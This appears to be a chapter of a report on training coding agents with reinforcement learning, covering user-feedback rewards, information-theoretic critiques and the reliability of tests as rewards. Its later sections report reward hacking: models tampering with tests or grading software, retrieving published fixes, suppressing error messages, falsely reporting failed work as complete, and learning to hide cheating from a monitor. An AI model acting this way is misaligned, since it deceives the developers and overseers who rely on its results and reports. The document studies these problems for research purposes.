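Companies that learn from users have to decide which reactions to count. ZenML, a company that makes machine-learning tools, summarises a discussion in which Cursor's staff considered several: whether users accept an edit, whether the code stays in place afterwards, whether users switch to another company's model, and whether they stop using Cursor altogether. They were wary of thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons because only some users press them, and a press may not reflect whether the task succeeded.

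A programmer leaving Cursor is a real business outcome for Cursor, but Cursor's data doesn't include the subscription company's customers. The programmer might also leave because of the price or a change of job, and no single edit would be responsible for that.

Supporters also disagree about how to turn reactions into a reward. Cursor's staff were enthusiastic about training a second model, called a reward model, to score the agent's work, if it could see what the user did next. They thought Cursor had enough feedback to retrain the reward model frequently, and that the agent could train against it for much longer without reward hacking. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team prefers to train directly on users' responses. It argues that a reward model reduces many different intentions to a fixed approximation, which a stronger agent will learn to exploit. Frequent retraining might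 answer that objection, but neither company has published a comparison of the two approaches.

Cursor also uses feedback to decide what to simulate. In *Recursive Model Improvement*, a talk about Cursor's methods, Robinson (2026) describes a slow outer loop and a fast inner one. In the outer loop, Cursor identifies the model's weaknesses from user ratings, A/B tests and staff reports. It then writes benchmarks and training tasks for those weaknesses, and the model improves against them in the inner loop. For one type of task, Cursor deletes a feature from a working program and rewards the agent for rebuilding it so that the tests pass. Automatic checks provide most of the training signal, and Robinson expects the largest gains in speed to come from the inner loop.

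### Learning from engineers' replies

The Qwen team ran the most detailed public study of what agents can learn from users' replies. It collected conversations between senior software engineers at its own company and a coding assistant during their daily work. The data contain 125,528 trajectories with 535,737 rounds, each made up of one message from the engineer and the assistant's complete response.

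Engineers rarely give a score, but their next message often contains a judgment. "Revert to the previous version" is a clear rejection. An engineer who rephrases the same request is probably rejecting the last response too. The team told a language model to label each reply as positive, negative or neutral, cite the words that supported the label, and choose neutral when in doubt. A separate label recorded whether the engineer's judgment was fair, to keep the model's own opinion of the work from affecting the first label.

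Of the messages after each conversation's opening request, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Engineers who get what they want usually move on to the next request. Of the negative messages, 56.6% were about mistakes in carrying out the work and 21.1% were about misunderstood requests. Others complained that the assistant had left something out or made changes nobody had asked for.

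The labelling model judged 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations reasonable. It also gave negative labels to 60.8% of the rounds in conversations it considered failures, compared with 7.6% in those it considered successes. The team treats this agreement between round and conversation labels as a cross-check, but it is a weak one because the same model produced both.

To train on the labels, the team adapted KTO, a method that learns from separate examples of good and bad output and doesn't need them in matched pairs. The team's version, span-level KTO, works on spans. A span is the assistant's response to one complete request, and it takes its label from the engineer's reaction. The method first measures how far training has changed the probability of a span:

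r = Σ [log π(y) − log π₀(y)]

The sum runs over every token y in the span. π(y) is the probability that the model now gives the token in its context, and π₀(y) is the probability that the model gave it before this training. A positive r means that the span has become more likely. The training then tries to make this loss as low as possible:

- for an approved span, loss = −λ₁ × σ(β(r − z))
- for a rejected span, loss = −λ₂ × σ(−β(r − z))

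Here z is a running average of r over all labelled spans, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights given to approved and rejected spans. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how quickly the output approaches those limits.

Suppose a rejected span has an r of 50 while the average is 10. With β at 0.01, the team's best setting, and λ₂ at 1, the loss is −σ(−0.4), or −0.40. If training makes the span less likely, lowering its r to −30, the loss falls to −0.60. Training makes approved spans more likely. Because σ flattens at both ends, a span whose r has already moved far from the average has little further effect on training. On neutral spans, the model learns to imitate the assistant's output.

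GRPO would give a whole attempt one score. Span-level KTO can penalize the second response in a conversation without penalizing the first or third, because the engineer has in effect marked where things went wrong.

The team compared the method with two simpler ones that used the same conversations. One imitated every response equally. The other gave approved responses a weight of 1.2 and rejected ones a weight of 0.8:

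| Benchmark | Equal imitation | Weighted imitation | Span-level KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54.2% | 55.2% | 59.8% |
| OctoBench | 62.3% | 67.0% | 67.4% |

On Aone-bench, an internal set of software-engineering tasks, the best checkpoint from equal imitation scored 14.8% and the best from span-level KTO scored 28.1%. Both methods learned from the same conversations, so the difference is good evidence that the engineers' reactions contain information that imitation misses.

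The rejected responses were useful too. When the team left them out of the imitation training entirely, the average score on three SWE-bench collections fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. In a rejected response, the agent may have found the right file and run the right commands before making the edit that the engineer rejected.

The model trained with span-level KTO also behaved better on tasks it failed. A judging agent scored it 34.5% higher on efficiency and 26.5% higher on communication than the model trained by equal imitation, because it made fewer pointless retries and explained problems more clearly. A test suite would not detect these improvements, which an engineer taking over an unfinished task would value.

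This study used span-level KTO, which is preference training on recorded conversations, so it doesn't show that RLVR can learn from users. The model makes no new attempts during training for a verifier to score. The Qwen team describes current uses of feedback as largely offline and lists learning during deployment as future work. The results, which come mostly from benchmarks that run tests, show that engineers' reactions help a model pass tests. The team did not give the new model to the engineers to see whether they rejected less of its work.

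### The satisfied programmer and the overcharged customer

A user's reaction is itself a proxy for a business outcome. Suppose the programmer at the subscription company reads the faulty billing patch, likes it and asks the agent to update the invoice template. The edit stays in the code and no complaint follows, so the patch earns a good reward. The first wrong invoice goes out a month later. By then, at one update every five hours, Cursor could have released about 140 more versions of its model.

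Silver and Sutton's distinction helps explain the problem. A programmer who approves a patch after reading it is prejudging it, like the expert with the recipe, while one who runs the code and pastes in an error message is reporting a consequence. Several of the Qwen team's examples of positive replies are prejudgments, such as an engineer approving a plan with "do it" before the assistant has changed any code. Many of the negative examples are error messages or reports that something still doesn't work. Complaints may therefore be the more trustworthy signal, though they cover only the faults that engineers notice during the conversation.

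Supporters expect the gap to narrow as agents take on longer tasks. Jackson and colleagues predict that users will respond less often but will judge a complete result, which should make each response more informative. In a late 2025 Latent Space interview, *IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*, Cursor's Ashvin Nair argues that reinforcement learning doesn't generalise well beyond the tasks it trains on, so companies have to bring economically useful work into the training. He wants the product to contain the whole process of writing code, checking logs and debugging. An agent working inside such a product could at least see an outage that followed its own change. Nair's premise about generalisation fits poorly with the results of Ma and colleagues and of Surge AI, whose models improved on kinds of work that were not in their training.

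Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A version for the subscription company could learn from the programmers who know about the discounts, and perhaps from the support staff who hear the complaints. But each update in real-time RL uses billions of tokens from all of Composer's users, because any one reaction provides so little information. A single company would produce far fewer reactions, and only a handful would concern what happens to a discount when a customer upgrades.

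## The case that outcomes teach too little

Sceptics think a single user's reaction carries too little information, and that the same is true of any reward given at the end of a task, even a perfectly accurate one. A model can learn from such a reward that its attempt failed without learning why, and sceptics think judgement comes mostly from knowing why.

The best-known sceptics disagree about what the problem is. Andrej Karpathy objects that training spreads one result over a whole attempt. Toby Ord calculates how little information the result contains. Ilya Sutskever thinks models apply what they learn too narrowly. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy and Sutskever for his podcast, thinks this kind of training can't replace learning on the job.

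### One verdict for the whole attempt

Karpathy worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led AI at Tesla. In Patel's *AGI is still a decade away*, an interview from October 2025, he imagines a model that attempts a mathematics problem a hundred times and gets the right answer in three. Training makes every token of those three attempts more likely, including the wrong turns. Karpathy calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". He says a person would look back and decide which parts of the work had gone well, and that he saw nothing in the language models of the time that did the same.

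Some of this noise cancels out over many groups. If a pointless search is as common in failed attempts as in successful ones, GRPO makes it more likely about as often as less likely. But this averaging takes more attempts than a single company's deployments can supply, though a sandbox can supply enough.

Karpathy also doubts the obvious remedy of having a second language model score each step. He describes a training run in which the judge gave full marks to mathematics solutions that began sensibly and ended in "dhdhdhdh". He expects such a judge to work for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for 100 or 1,000. Chan and colleagues' legal model is evidence for his view, since it learned to fool its judge. But his limit looks too strict for a judge with a narrower task. The judge in ThinkingBox answered only specific yes-or-no questions, and the model improved over 50 training steps.

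Karpathy still considers reinforcement learning better than the imitation learning that came before it. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an expert's solution to copy, and it can find solutions that no person would think of.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, makes the argument numerical in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He measures information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model passes a task with probability p, the average information in one result is at most:

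H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A predictable result contains less. At a pass rate of 1%, a failure provides only 0.0145 bits. A success provides 6.6 bits but comes once in a hundred attempts, so the average is 0.08. For attempts of 200,000 tokens, the formula gives:

| Pass rate | Bits per attempt, at most | Bits per token | Chance that eight attempts all get the same result |
|---|---|---|---|
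| 50% | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.8% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 43% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 92% |
| 99% | 0.08 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 92% |

The last column matters because GRPO provides no learning signal when all the results in a group are identical. The bottom row is a particular problem for businesses, which may want an agent that succeeds more than 99% of the time. As Ord points out, a model that is already competent at a task gets little information from practising it.

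Ord compares this with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text and can learn from every token. He estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits of information early in pre-training and about 3 bits for most of it. Three bits is about seven million times as much as each token provides in a 200,000-token attempt at a task with a 1% pass rate.

In an essay on the same calculation, Patel illustrates the difference with the phrase "The sky is". When a model predicts the wrong next word in pre-training, the training text supplies the right one, "blue". A model trained only on passes and failures might output "halcyon" and learn only that it was wrong, with some 100,000 other tokens left to try.

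A human engineer gets feedback closer to the word "blue". Suppose the subscription company discovers the overcharging and writes an incident report. If the fault was equally likely to be in any of 4,096 functions, naming the right one provides 12 bits, about 150 times as much as a pass or fail at a 1% pass rate. The report also explains the cause: the code took the new price from the public price list. An engineer who reads it can look for the same mistake elsewhere. Patel similarly argues that an entrepreneur on her second company learned very little of what she knows just from whether the first one succeeded or failed.

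Ord cautions that his numbers are upper limits, and a model may learn much less in either kind of training. Information also varies in value, since whether a task succeeded is nearly always worth knowing and the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely is. His best guess is that reinforcement learning makes models very capable in the areas developers train on but adds little ability outside them. For example, DeepMind's game-playing agents became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

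In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also estimates from OpenAI's benchmark results that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more computing when the model is used. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind this estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

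### Why a few bits can be enough

In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, Millidge (2026) accepts the count of bits but finds it hard to reconcile with experience. Reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, which pre-training never does. He argues that most of the information in pre-training concerns the wording of text and has little to do with whether a task succeeds. Because the reward concerns only task success, he argues, all of its few bits are useful for improving the model.

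A model that already has the right skill needs only enough information to select it. Picking one strategy out of 1,024 equally likely ones takes 10 bits of information, which could in principle come from as few as 10 attempts at a 50% pass rate, or 124 at a 1% pass rate.

The ThinkingBox experiment used 7,200 graded attempts over 50 training steps, so the rewards contained at most 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes, about the size of a paragraph of plain text. Yet the model became much more consistent, though it didn't solve a wider range of tasks. We would expect this result if the rewards mainly taught it to choose more reliably among things it could already do.

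This answers the claim that a pass or fail contains too little information to be useful, but Millidge acknowledges that the information is still scarce. Reinforcement learning can't teach a model a language from scratch, and it works only when the model already succeeds some of the time. Developers therefore first train the model on many examples of similar work, a stage called mid-training.

Millidge also assumes, in a footnote, that the reward measures exactly what the developers want. The billing tests don't measure that, so a model could train on that issue indefinitely without learning anything about discounts. Rewards based on business outcomes would at least measure the right thing, but those outcomes come late and rarely, and they have many causes.

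### Using the error message

An agent's environment contains far more information than its reward does. A failed test prints the expected and actual values, and a server log may show which line crashed. Hernandez (2025) points out that rewards for individual tokens could provide information in proportion to the length of an attempt. On this view, developers choose to limit the reward to one bit per attempt, which reinforcement learning doesn't require.

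Ord anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory contain 32 bits, but doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful ones. Ma and colleagues' gains from partial credit and an audit suggest that even a few useful bits can improve training.

Most of the information in an error message never reaches the model's parameters. The agent reads the message during the attempt and may fix the mistake at once. But GRPO, as Li and colleagues used it, updates the model only on tokens the model wrote. If the attempt passes, the model becomes more likely to respond the same way to similar messages. It doesn't learn to predict the message, so next time it may have to repeat the mistake before correcting it.

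Other methods make fuller use of what people write. Dong and colleagues trained their model on programmers' corrections, and the Qwen team used engineers' replies to find the response that went wrong. A company could likewise turn an incident report into a training example or a new test. This is the most complete answer to the calculation of bits per attempt, but the sceptics' main point still holds, because the model would be learning from somebody's explanation of the outcome, which contains much more information than the outcome itself.

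### Skills that stay where they were learned

More information wouldn't satisfy Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist. In Patel's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a November 2025 interview, Sutskever describes asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when he points that out, it apologises and brings back the first. He finds it hard to understand how a model can do this and also score so well on difficult tests.

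One of Sutskever's explanations is that the people who design the training want good benchmark results when a model comes out, so they build training tasks that resemble the benchmarks. He compares the model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while another student practises for 100 hours and also does well. He and Patel expect the second student to have the better career, because that student has a more general ability. Sutskever thinks that models generalise "dramatically worse than people".

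As Sutskever notes, a model that takes thousands of steps to produce a solution learns nothing until somebody grades it. He expects developers to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through how well an attempt is going. But he thinks a model can learn the same things without a value function, only more slowly. Value functions would therefore help a model learn the same narrow skill faster, without addressing his main complaint.

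Sutskever's evidence is an analogy and an anecdote. Ma and colleagues and Surge AI both reported transfer between kinds of work, which counts against the strongest form of his view. However, both measured it with benchmarks, and Sutskever's complaint is that benchmark scores overstate usefulness.

### Learning one company's work

Patel's (2025) own argument starts from his attempts to use language models to produce his podcast. He rates them five out of ten at tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and complains that they don't improve with practice. His human editors became very good by noticing what he and the audience liked, without anyone having to build a training environment for each part of their job.

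He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. Each student makes one attempt and leaves at the first mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. No student learns the saxophone this way, however good the notes become.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do that would be easy. Patel thinks this misses the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and the next small task would need its own training. The subscription company has the same problem. Somebody could build a training environment for discount faults, but the next fault might involve refunds or tax, and an engineer who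 understood the business would need no special training for either.

Patel also suggests why rewards might fail to teach judgement even when they are plentiful. Suppose a model can pass a task either by matching it to a familiar trick or by thinking about the whole system. The model often tries the trick and is rewarded, so the trick becomes more common, while the careful approach is tried so rarely that it is almost never rewarded. Patel presents this as a possible explanation for why models that win coding competitions still leave obvious bugs, but he reports no experiment that tests it.

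AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote in reply to the June essay that people may learn on the job in much the same way. They notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and they adjust. He thinks current models learn less from each experience than people do and are worse at judging their own work, but that both differences are of degree and are shrinking. If he is right, the objection could weaken steadily without a new method.

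Patel has since conceded that waste may not matter commercially. He estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that models see close to a million times as many words as a person does by adulthood. Developers can afford this because they spread the cost over billions of sessions. That works for tasks that many customers share, such as fixing a failing test. But the subscription company's rule about discounts matters only to that company, which would have to pay the whole cost of teaching it.

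### What the progress of agents shows

In October 2025, Karpathy thought it would take about a decade to make agents work properly. By February 2026 he had changed his mind about coding agents, writing that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since" and could now get through large, long tasks (quoted in Willison, 2026). Between these two statements he also praised RLVR, saying that it leads models to develop strategies that look like reasoning, such as breaking a problem into intermediate calculations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

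The improvement is strong evidence against Karpathy's timetable, at least for coding, but much weaker evidence against the arguments about information. Nobody has published how much of the improvement came from rewards at the end of tasks, and Patel attributes most recent progress to more and better data, much of it written by experts. If Ord is right, we should expect good coding agents, because software is one of the areas where developers have concentrated their training. According to The Decoder (2025), Sutskever has clarified that he, too, expects scaling up current methods to keep bringing improvements, though "something important" will still be missing.

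A fairer test of the sceptics would look at judgement that no one had trained for. So far the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* describes a model that excels at code and mathematics but gives bad advice on whether to walk 50 metres to a car wash. Karpathy's account of his own work is more relevant to a business. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he had switched to programming mostly in English and left much of the coding to agents. He still had to work out what to build and why, and he felt he was becoming the bottleneck.

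## Whether code that passes the checks works in practice

Ord's count of bits and Millidge's reply both assume that the reward measures the right thing. A coding agent's reward usually comes from a compiler or a test suite. Several groups have compared these checks with stricter judgments of the same code, and others have studied what happens when a model trains against a check for a long time. Training can make a decent check unreliable, because a model that makes thousands of attempts will sometimes find a gap in the check by chance and earn a reward for it.

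### Code that compiles

Li and colleagues studied the weakest check in common use, which is whether the code compiles. They collected cases from a company's internal build system where a C or C++ program had stopped compiling and a developer had repaired it. An agent then had to repair the program itself. The repositories had a median of about 1,300 source files, and the median repair changed three lines. There were no tests to run during training, so the compiler provided the only automatic feedback.

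The researchers state their idea of weak feedback formally. For an attempt τ, C(τ) is 1 if the patched code compiles and 0 if it doesn't. S(τ) is 1 if the patch correctly repairs the fault and 0 if it doesn't. Feedback is weak when:

- C(τ) = 0 means that S(τ) = 0
- C(τ) = 1 leaves open whether S(τ) is 0 or 1

Even after the best training run, the model's patches compiled on about 90% of the 400 test tasks but were correct on 53%, so about two in five of the patches that compiled were wrong.

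Li and colleagues used a second language model, Kimi K2.5, to judge correctness without tests. If a patch compiled, the model compared it with the developer's repair, excluding any unrelated changes the developer had made at the same time. To be judged correct, the patch had to do the same thing as the repair, but its code could look different.

When the researchers rewarded the model for compiling and nothing else, the share of patches that compiled rose quickly and then fell back. The share of correct repairs stayed flat or dropped slightly. GRPO can't prevent this, because it only compares the rewards it receives. Suppose that two of eight attempts repair the fault, two compile because they delete code the program needs, and four don't compile. A compile-only reward treats the first four alike. Li and colleagues' layered reward gives 0 for a patch that doesn't compile, 0.5 for one that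 compiles but is wrong, and 1 for a correct repair:

| Attempts | Compile-only reward | Advantage | Layered reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct repairs | 1 | +1.00 | 1 | +1.51 |
| Two that delete needed code | 1 | +1.00 | 0.5 | +0.30 |
| Four that don't compile | 0 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.90 |

The layered reward still slightly encourages deleting the code as long as most attempts fail, but discourages it once correct repairs push the group's average reward above 0.5.

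Li and colleagues also scored each step of an attempt that compiled. Kimi K2.5 gave a step a number between 0 and 1, with low scores for rereading a file and higher ones for edits in the right direction or for running the compiler. Adding these scores to the reward could have favoured attempts with more steps. Instead, the researchers used them to decide how strongly each step should count in the update:

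weight = step's score / average score in the attempt

If an attempt has two equally long steps that score 0.9 and 0.3, the average is 0.6, so the weights are 1.5 and 0.5. If the attempt did worse than its group, the weights swap, and the step that scored 0.3 gets most of the penalty.

Some attempts score 0 because of failures outside the model, such as the sandbox not starting or the compiler running out of memory. Li and colleagues left these attempts out of the training update. When the model got stuck repeating itself, they counted only its last step. In early trials, removing any one of these controls often made training collapse, so they kept all of them in every run they reported. We therefore don't know how much of the improvement came from the controls.

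The runs compare as follows:

| Training | Correct repairs on the 400 test tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| 1 for a correct repair, otherwise 0 | 47.5% |
| Layered reward | 48.0% |
| Layered reward and step scores | 53.0% |
| Layered reward and imitation of a model with hints, two versions | about 35% and 36% |

The full method later reached 53.5%. Li and colleagues say the half mark for compiling made training more stable, but it changed accuracy by only two tasks out of 400. Checking for correctness at all seems to have mattered much more. The evidence for the step scores is stronger. The run with them solved 36 tasks that the run without them missed, and missed 16 that the other solved, a difference that chance would rarely produce. It also averaged 17 steps per task instead of 23.5.

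The last row of the table bears on Hernandez's point that rewards for individual tokens could contain far more information than a single score. Li and colleagues gave one copy of the model a hint about the repair, then penalised the unhinted copy wherever its choice of tokens differed. In one version, the unhinted copy learned from attempts made with the hint. In the other, it made its own attempts and the hinted copy scored them. Both did worse than the layered reward alone. The first version learned to stop early, after about 12 steps, often with the repair incomplete. The second became worse at making edits and at knowing when to stop. Li and colleagues suggest that a few decisions determine whether a repair works, while most tokens are file paths, formatting and commentary, so a signal spread over every token mostly teaches the model to write like the hinted copy.

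Kimi K2.5 both rewarded the patches and graded the final test, so the model might have learned to write patches that Kimi would approve whether or not they worked. To check this, two people who knew the build system labelled 400 patches that had compiled, without seeing Kimi's grades, and a third settled their disagreements. Kimi's grades matched the human labels on 90% of the patches. Of the 200 patches Kimi had approved, 24 were wrong, including 11 that hid the error message without fixing its cause. Correcting for Kimi's grading errors raises the estimated gain from step scores from five percentage points to about six.

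The improvement is therefore real, at least for one model on one company's build failures. But the better reward required a developer's repair for every task. Li and colleagues began with 12,618 build failures and ended with 1,510 usable tasks. The subscription company could reward correct billing code in the same way only if somebody had already written a correct version.

### What maintainers think of patches that pass

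Most training for coding agents relies on tests. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of the tests in SWE-bench Verified with the opinions of the projects' maintainers.

Four maintainers from the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches by five models. They treated each patch like an ordinary pull request, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it, and either accepted it or asked for changes. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

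Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 patches that people had written and the projects had really merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure:

corrected rate = observed rate / 0.68

Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. On average, the share of tasks on which maintainers accepted a model's patch was 34.9 percentage points below the model's test score. After correction, the gap was 24.2 points. The correction would raise an acceptance rate of 34%, for example, to 50%.

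The correction assumes that maintainers reject good patches by a model about as often as good patches by a person. The two rates may differ slightly, since the human patches had already been reviewed once and a maintainer might have recognised some of them. But the gap is several times larger than its statistical error and appears in all three projects.

Maintainers refused patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't fix the problem, it fixed the problem but broke other code, or it was poorly written or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than the version before it, but it also produced more patches that passed the tests and, according to maintainers, didn't fix the issue. For later Claude models, a larger share of the problems involved code quality. For a business, a patch that doesn't fix the issue affects customers,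 while an untidy one makes work harder for the programmers who next change the code.

METR doesn't conclude that agents are unable to write acceptable patches, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after a maintainer's comments, as a human developer normally would. METR also thinks that better prompting could solve many of the problems. These points concern what agents can do, and they give little reason to trust the tests as a reward. In training, the first submitted patch earns the full reward if it passes, and no maintainer comments on it. A model trained this way would receive about half of its rewards for work that the project would send back.

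The newest model in the comparison was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the size of the gap today is uncertain. The data also don't show whether the gap is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, but when METR counted only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points and was no longer statistically clear.

### Tests that fail correct code

A bad test can also reject correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of the tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark.

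In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a detail that was missing from the description given to the model. One test imported a function by a particular name, so any solution that used a different name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that wasn't in the description. One of these tasks came from a pull request that fixed three issues, but the description covered only one.

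Suppose developers use GRPO to train a model on such a task, and all eight attempts solve the problem correctly, but only one happens to use the name the test expects. That attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each, although they are just as good. The model becomes less likely to repeat the seven correct solutions and more likely to guess at what a hidden test requires.

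OpenAI recommended a newer collection of tasks, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of the collection's 731 public tasks. Agents investigated tasks and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 broken. A separate group of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

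Meanwhile, models had gone from passing 23.3% of these tasks to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of those passes probably come from tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks. Models may also guess an unstated requirement or remember it. In the earlier audit, every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, which suggests that the models had seen those tasks in training.

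METR found less evidence than OpenAI that tests were too strict. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed patches, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one issue. The two results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that a good model kept failing, and those tasks are more likely to have unfair tests. Together, the results suggest that a typical failing patch is invalid, but that a task no attempt ever passes may well be faulty.

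The subscription company's tests, by contrast, check too little. A company that responds by adding many strict tests could easily also start rejecting correct code, if the tests require one particular way of calculating an invoice.

### Building on earlier code

A maintainer who complains about code quality is mostly predicting that the next change will be harder. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) had agents make the next change themselves. Each of their 69 tasks is a chain of 5 to 15 requests on one codebase. In one task, the agent builds an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then upgrades it, version by version, to 5.5. The agent starts each request from the code it left after the previous one and has two to four hours to finish.

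Zeng and colleagues prepared their tests more carefully than the makers of many earlier benchmarks did. They based the instructions and the tests on the same material, such as an official specification, and had experienced engineers look for mismatches. A solution must pass the tests for every request in the chain, and most of these tests also check that earlier features still work.

Nine leading models made four attempts at each task. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 56.8% of the individual requests but completed only 18.5% of the whole chains. For 38 of the 69 tasks, no model succeeded in any attempt.

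After passing one request, an agent passed the next 70.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% after failing one. A pass is therefore a useful sign that the code can support further work, but an agent with a 70% chance of passing each request would pass eight in a row only about 6% of the time.

The contrast between 70.2% and 14.1% doesn't prove that bad code caused the later failures. Weak models and hard tasks also produce failures at neighbouring steps, and a fault left over from one step can cause the next step's tests to fail. To separate these causes, researchers would have to start each request from a correct solution and compare the results. Zeng and colleagues leave that comparison to future work.

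In 52% of failed steps, the agent declared the work complete in its final report and mentioned no problem. In another 26%, it listed failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, usually with about an hour left. Few failures came from a lack of time.

Agents often stopped because their own tests passed. An agent that misreads a specification will write tests containing the same misreading, so the tests pass even though the code is wrong. One agent built software that lays out web pages and passed every public test, but it had implemented a feature called floats incorrectly. Only two public tests covered floats, compared with 22 hidden tests. In successful attempts, agents more often compared their work with something independent, such as an official test suite or the original program.

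The billing agent could make the same mistake. If it believes that an upgraded customer pays the public price, it will write a test that checks for that price. Zeng and colleagues' findings therefore support using checks that the agent didn't write. They also show why a company shouldn't reward the agent based on its own report of success.

### Earning the pass without doing the work

The tests discussed so far were wrong by accident. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for finding and exploiting such faults, as Cursor saw when Composer exploited two flaws in a reward based on its users. The Qwen team has published one of the most detailed accounts of the same problem with software tests.

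The team builds training tasks automatically from GitHub pull requests. It confirms that each task's tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code. This shows that the tests can detect the original fix, but not that they match the instruction the agent receives. Some instructions contain only a few words or refer to a private discussion. Some tests check behaviour unrelated to the request, or require the original programmer's exact typo.

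To remove such tasks, the team uses an agent that explores the repository, runs commands and reads the tests, then judges whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The team compared the agent's judgments with human labels using F1, a score out of 100 that falls when the agent misses cases or labels them wrongly. Different versions of the agent scored 91 to 95 on clarity and 75 to 81 on matching. Matching is harder to judge because the agent must work out from the code what the tests cover.

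The judge found far more faulty tasks among those the model never solved than among those it often solved. Without this check, a developer might mistake the faulty tasks for valuable hard problems and spend many attempts on them. Training on the tasks left after filtering improved results on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. *The Verification Horizon* treats this as evidence that filtering made the reward more reliable. That is a reasonable interpretation, although OpenAI found many faults in two of those three benchmarks.

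Filtering can't stop a model from passing a sound test dishonestly. The Qwen team divides the shortcuts it saw into two kinds. Some come from the environment, for example when the model can alter the tests or the grading software, or fit its code to the particular cases it sees. Others depend on what the model searches for, such as the published fix for the issue it is supposed to solve.

After the team removed later changes from the repositories' histories and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it, altering the grading software was no longer associated with passing. Attempts that altered it passed 41.5% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. Part of that difference may be because models tamper when they are already stuck. Only 4.3% of attempts retrieved the solution, but 72.3% of those passed.

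The team therefore added a behaviour monitor to training. It records each attempt's commands, network access, opened files and edits, and looks for patterns that suggest a shortcut. When it finds one, the training system penalises the tokens involved. Periodically, a reviewing agent reads recent attempts, especially ones that passed, and adds any new shortcuts to the monitor's list.

On average across three benchmarks, passes that the monitor flagged fell from 28.57% of attempts to 0.56%. Clean passes, meaning those it did not flag, rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Adding the two gives the score that an ordinary benchmark would report:

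| Benchmark | All passes, trained without monitor | All passes, trained with monitor | Clean passes, without | Clean passes, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% | 65.7% | 36.5% | 65.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% | 67.2% | 50.7% | 66.3% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 54.0% | 50.4% | 33.4% | 50.3% |
| Average | 68.8% | 61.1% | 40.2% | 60.5% |

The monitored model has a lower ordinary score than the unmonitored model on every benchmark. A company choosing by test results would therefore pick the unmonitored model, which cheated in more than half of its successes on SWE-bench Verified. This is probably the clearest evidence that a pass rate can rise while the ability it is meant to measure gets worse. Passes without cheating fell sharply late in the unmonitored run, even while the overall pass rate could stay high.

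The rise in clean passes is harder to interpret because the model was trained to avoid triggering the same monitor that counted them. Some of those passes may rely on shortcuts that the monitor didn't detect. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model first cheated openly and, under stronger training pressure, learned to hide its intentions while continuing to cheat. The Qwen team's regular reviews make undetected shortcuts less likely but can't rule them out. A more favourable explanation for the rise is that the model could already solve many of the tasks honestly but had learned that looking up the answer was easier.

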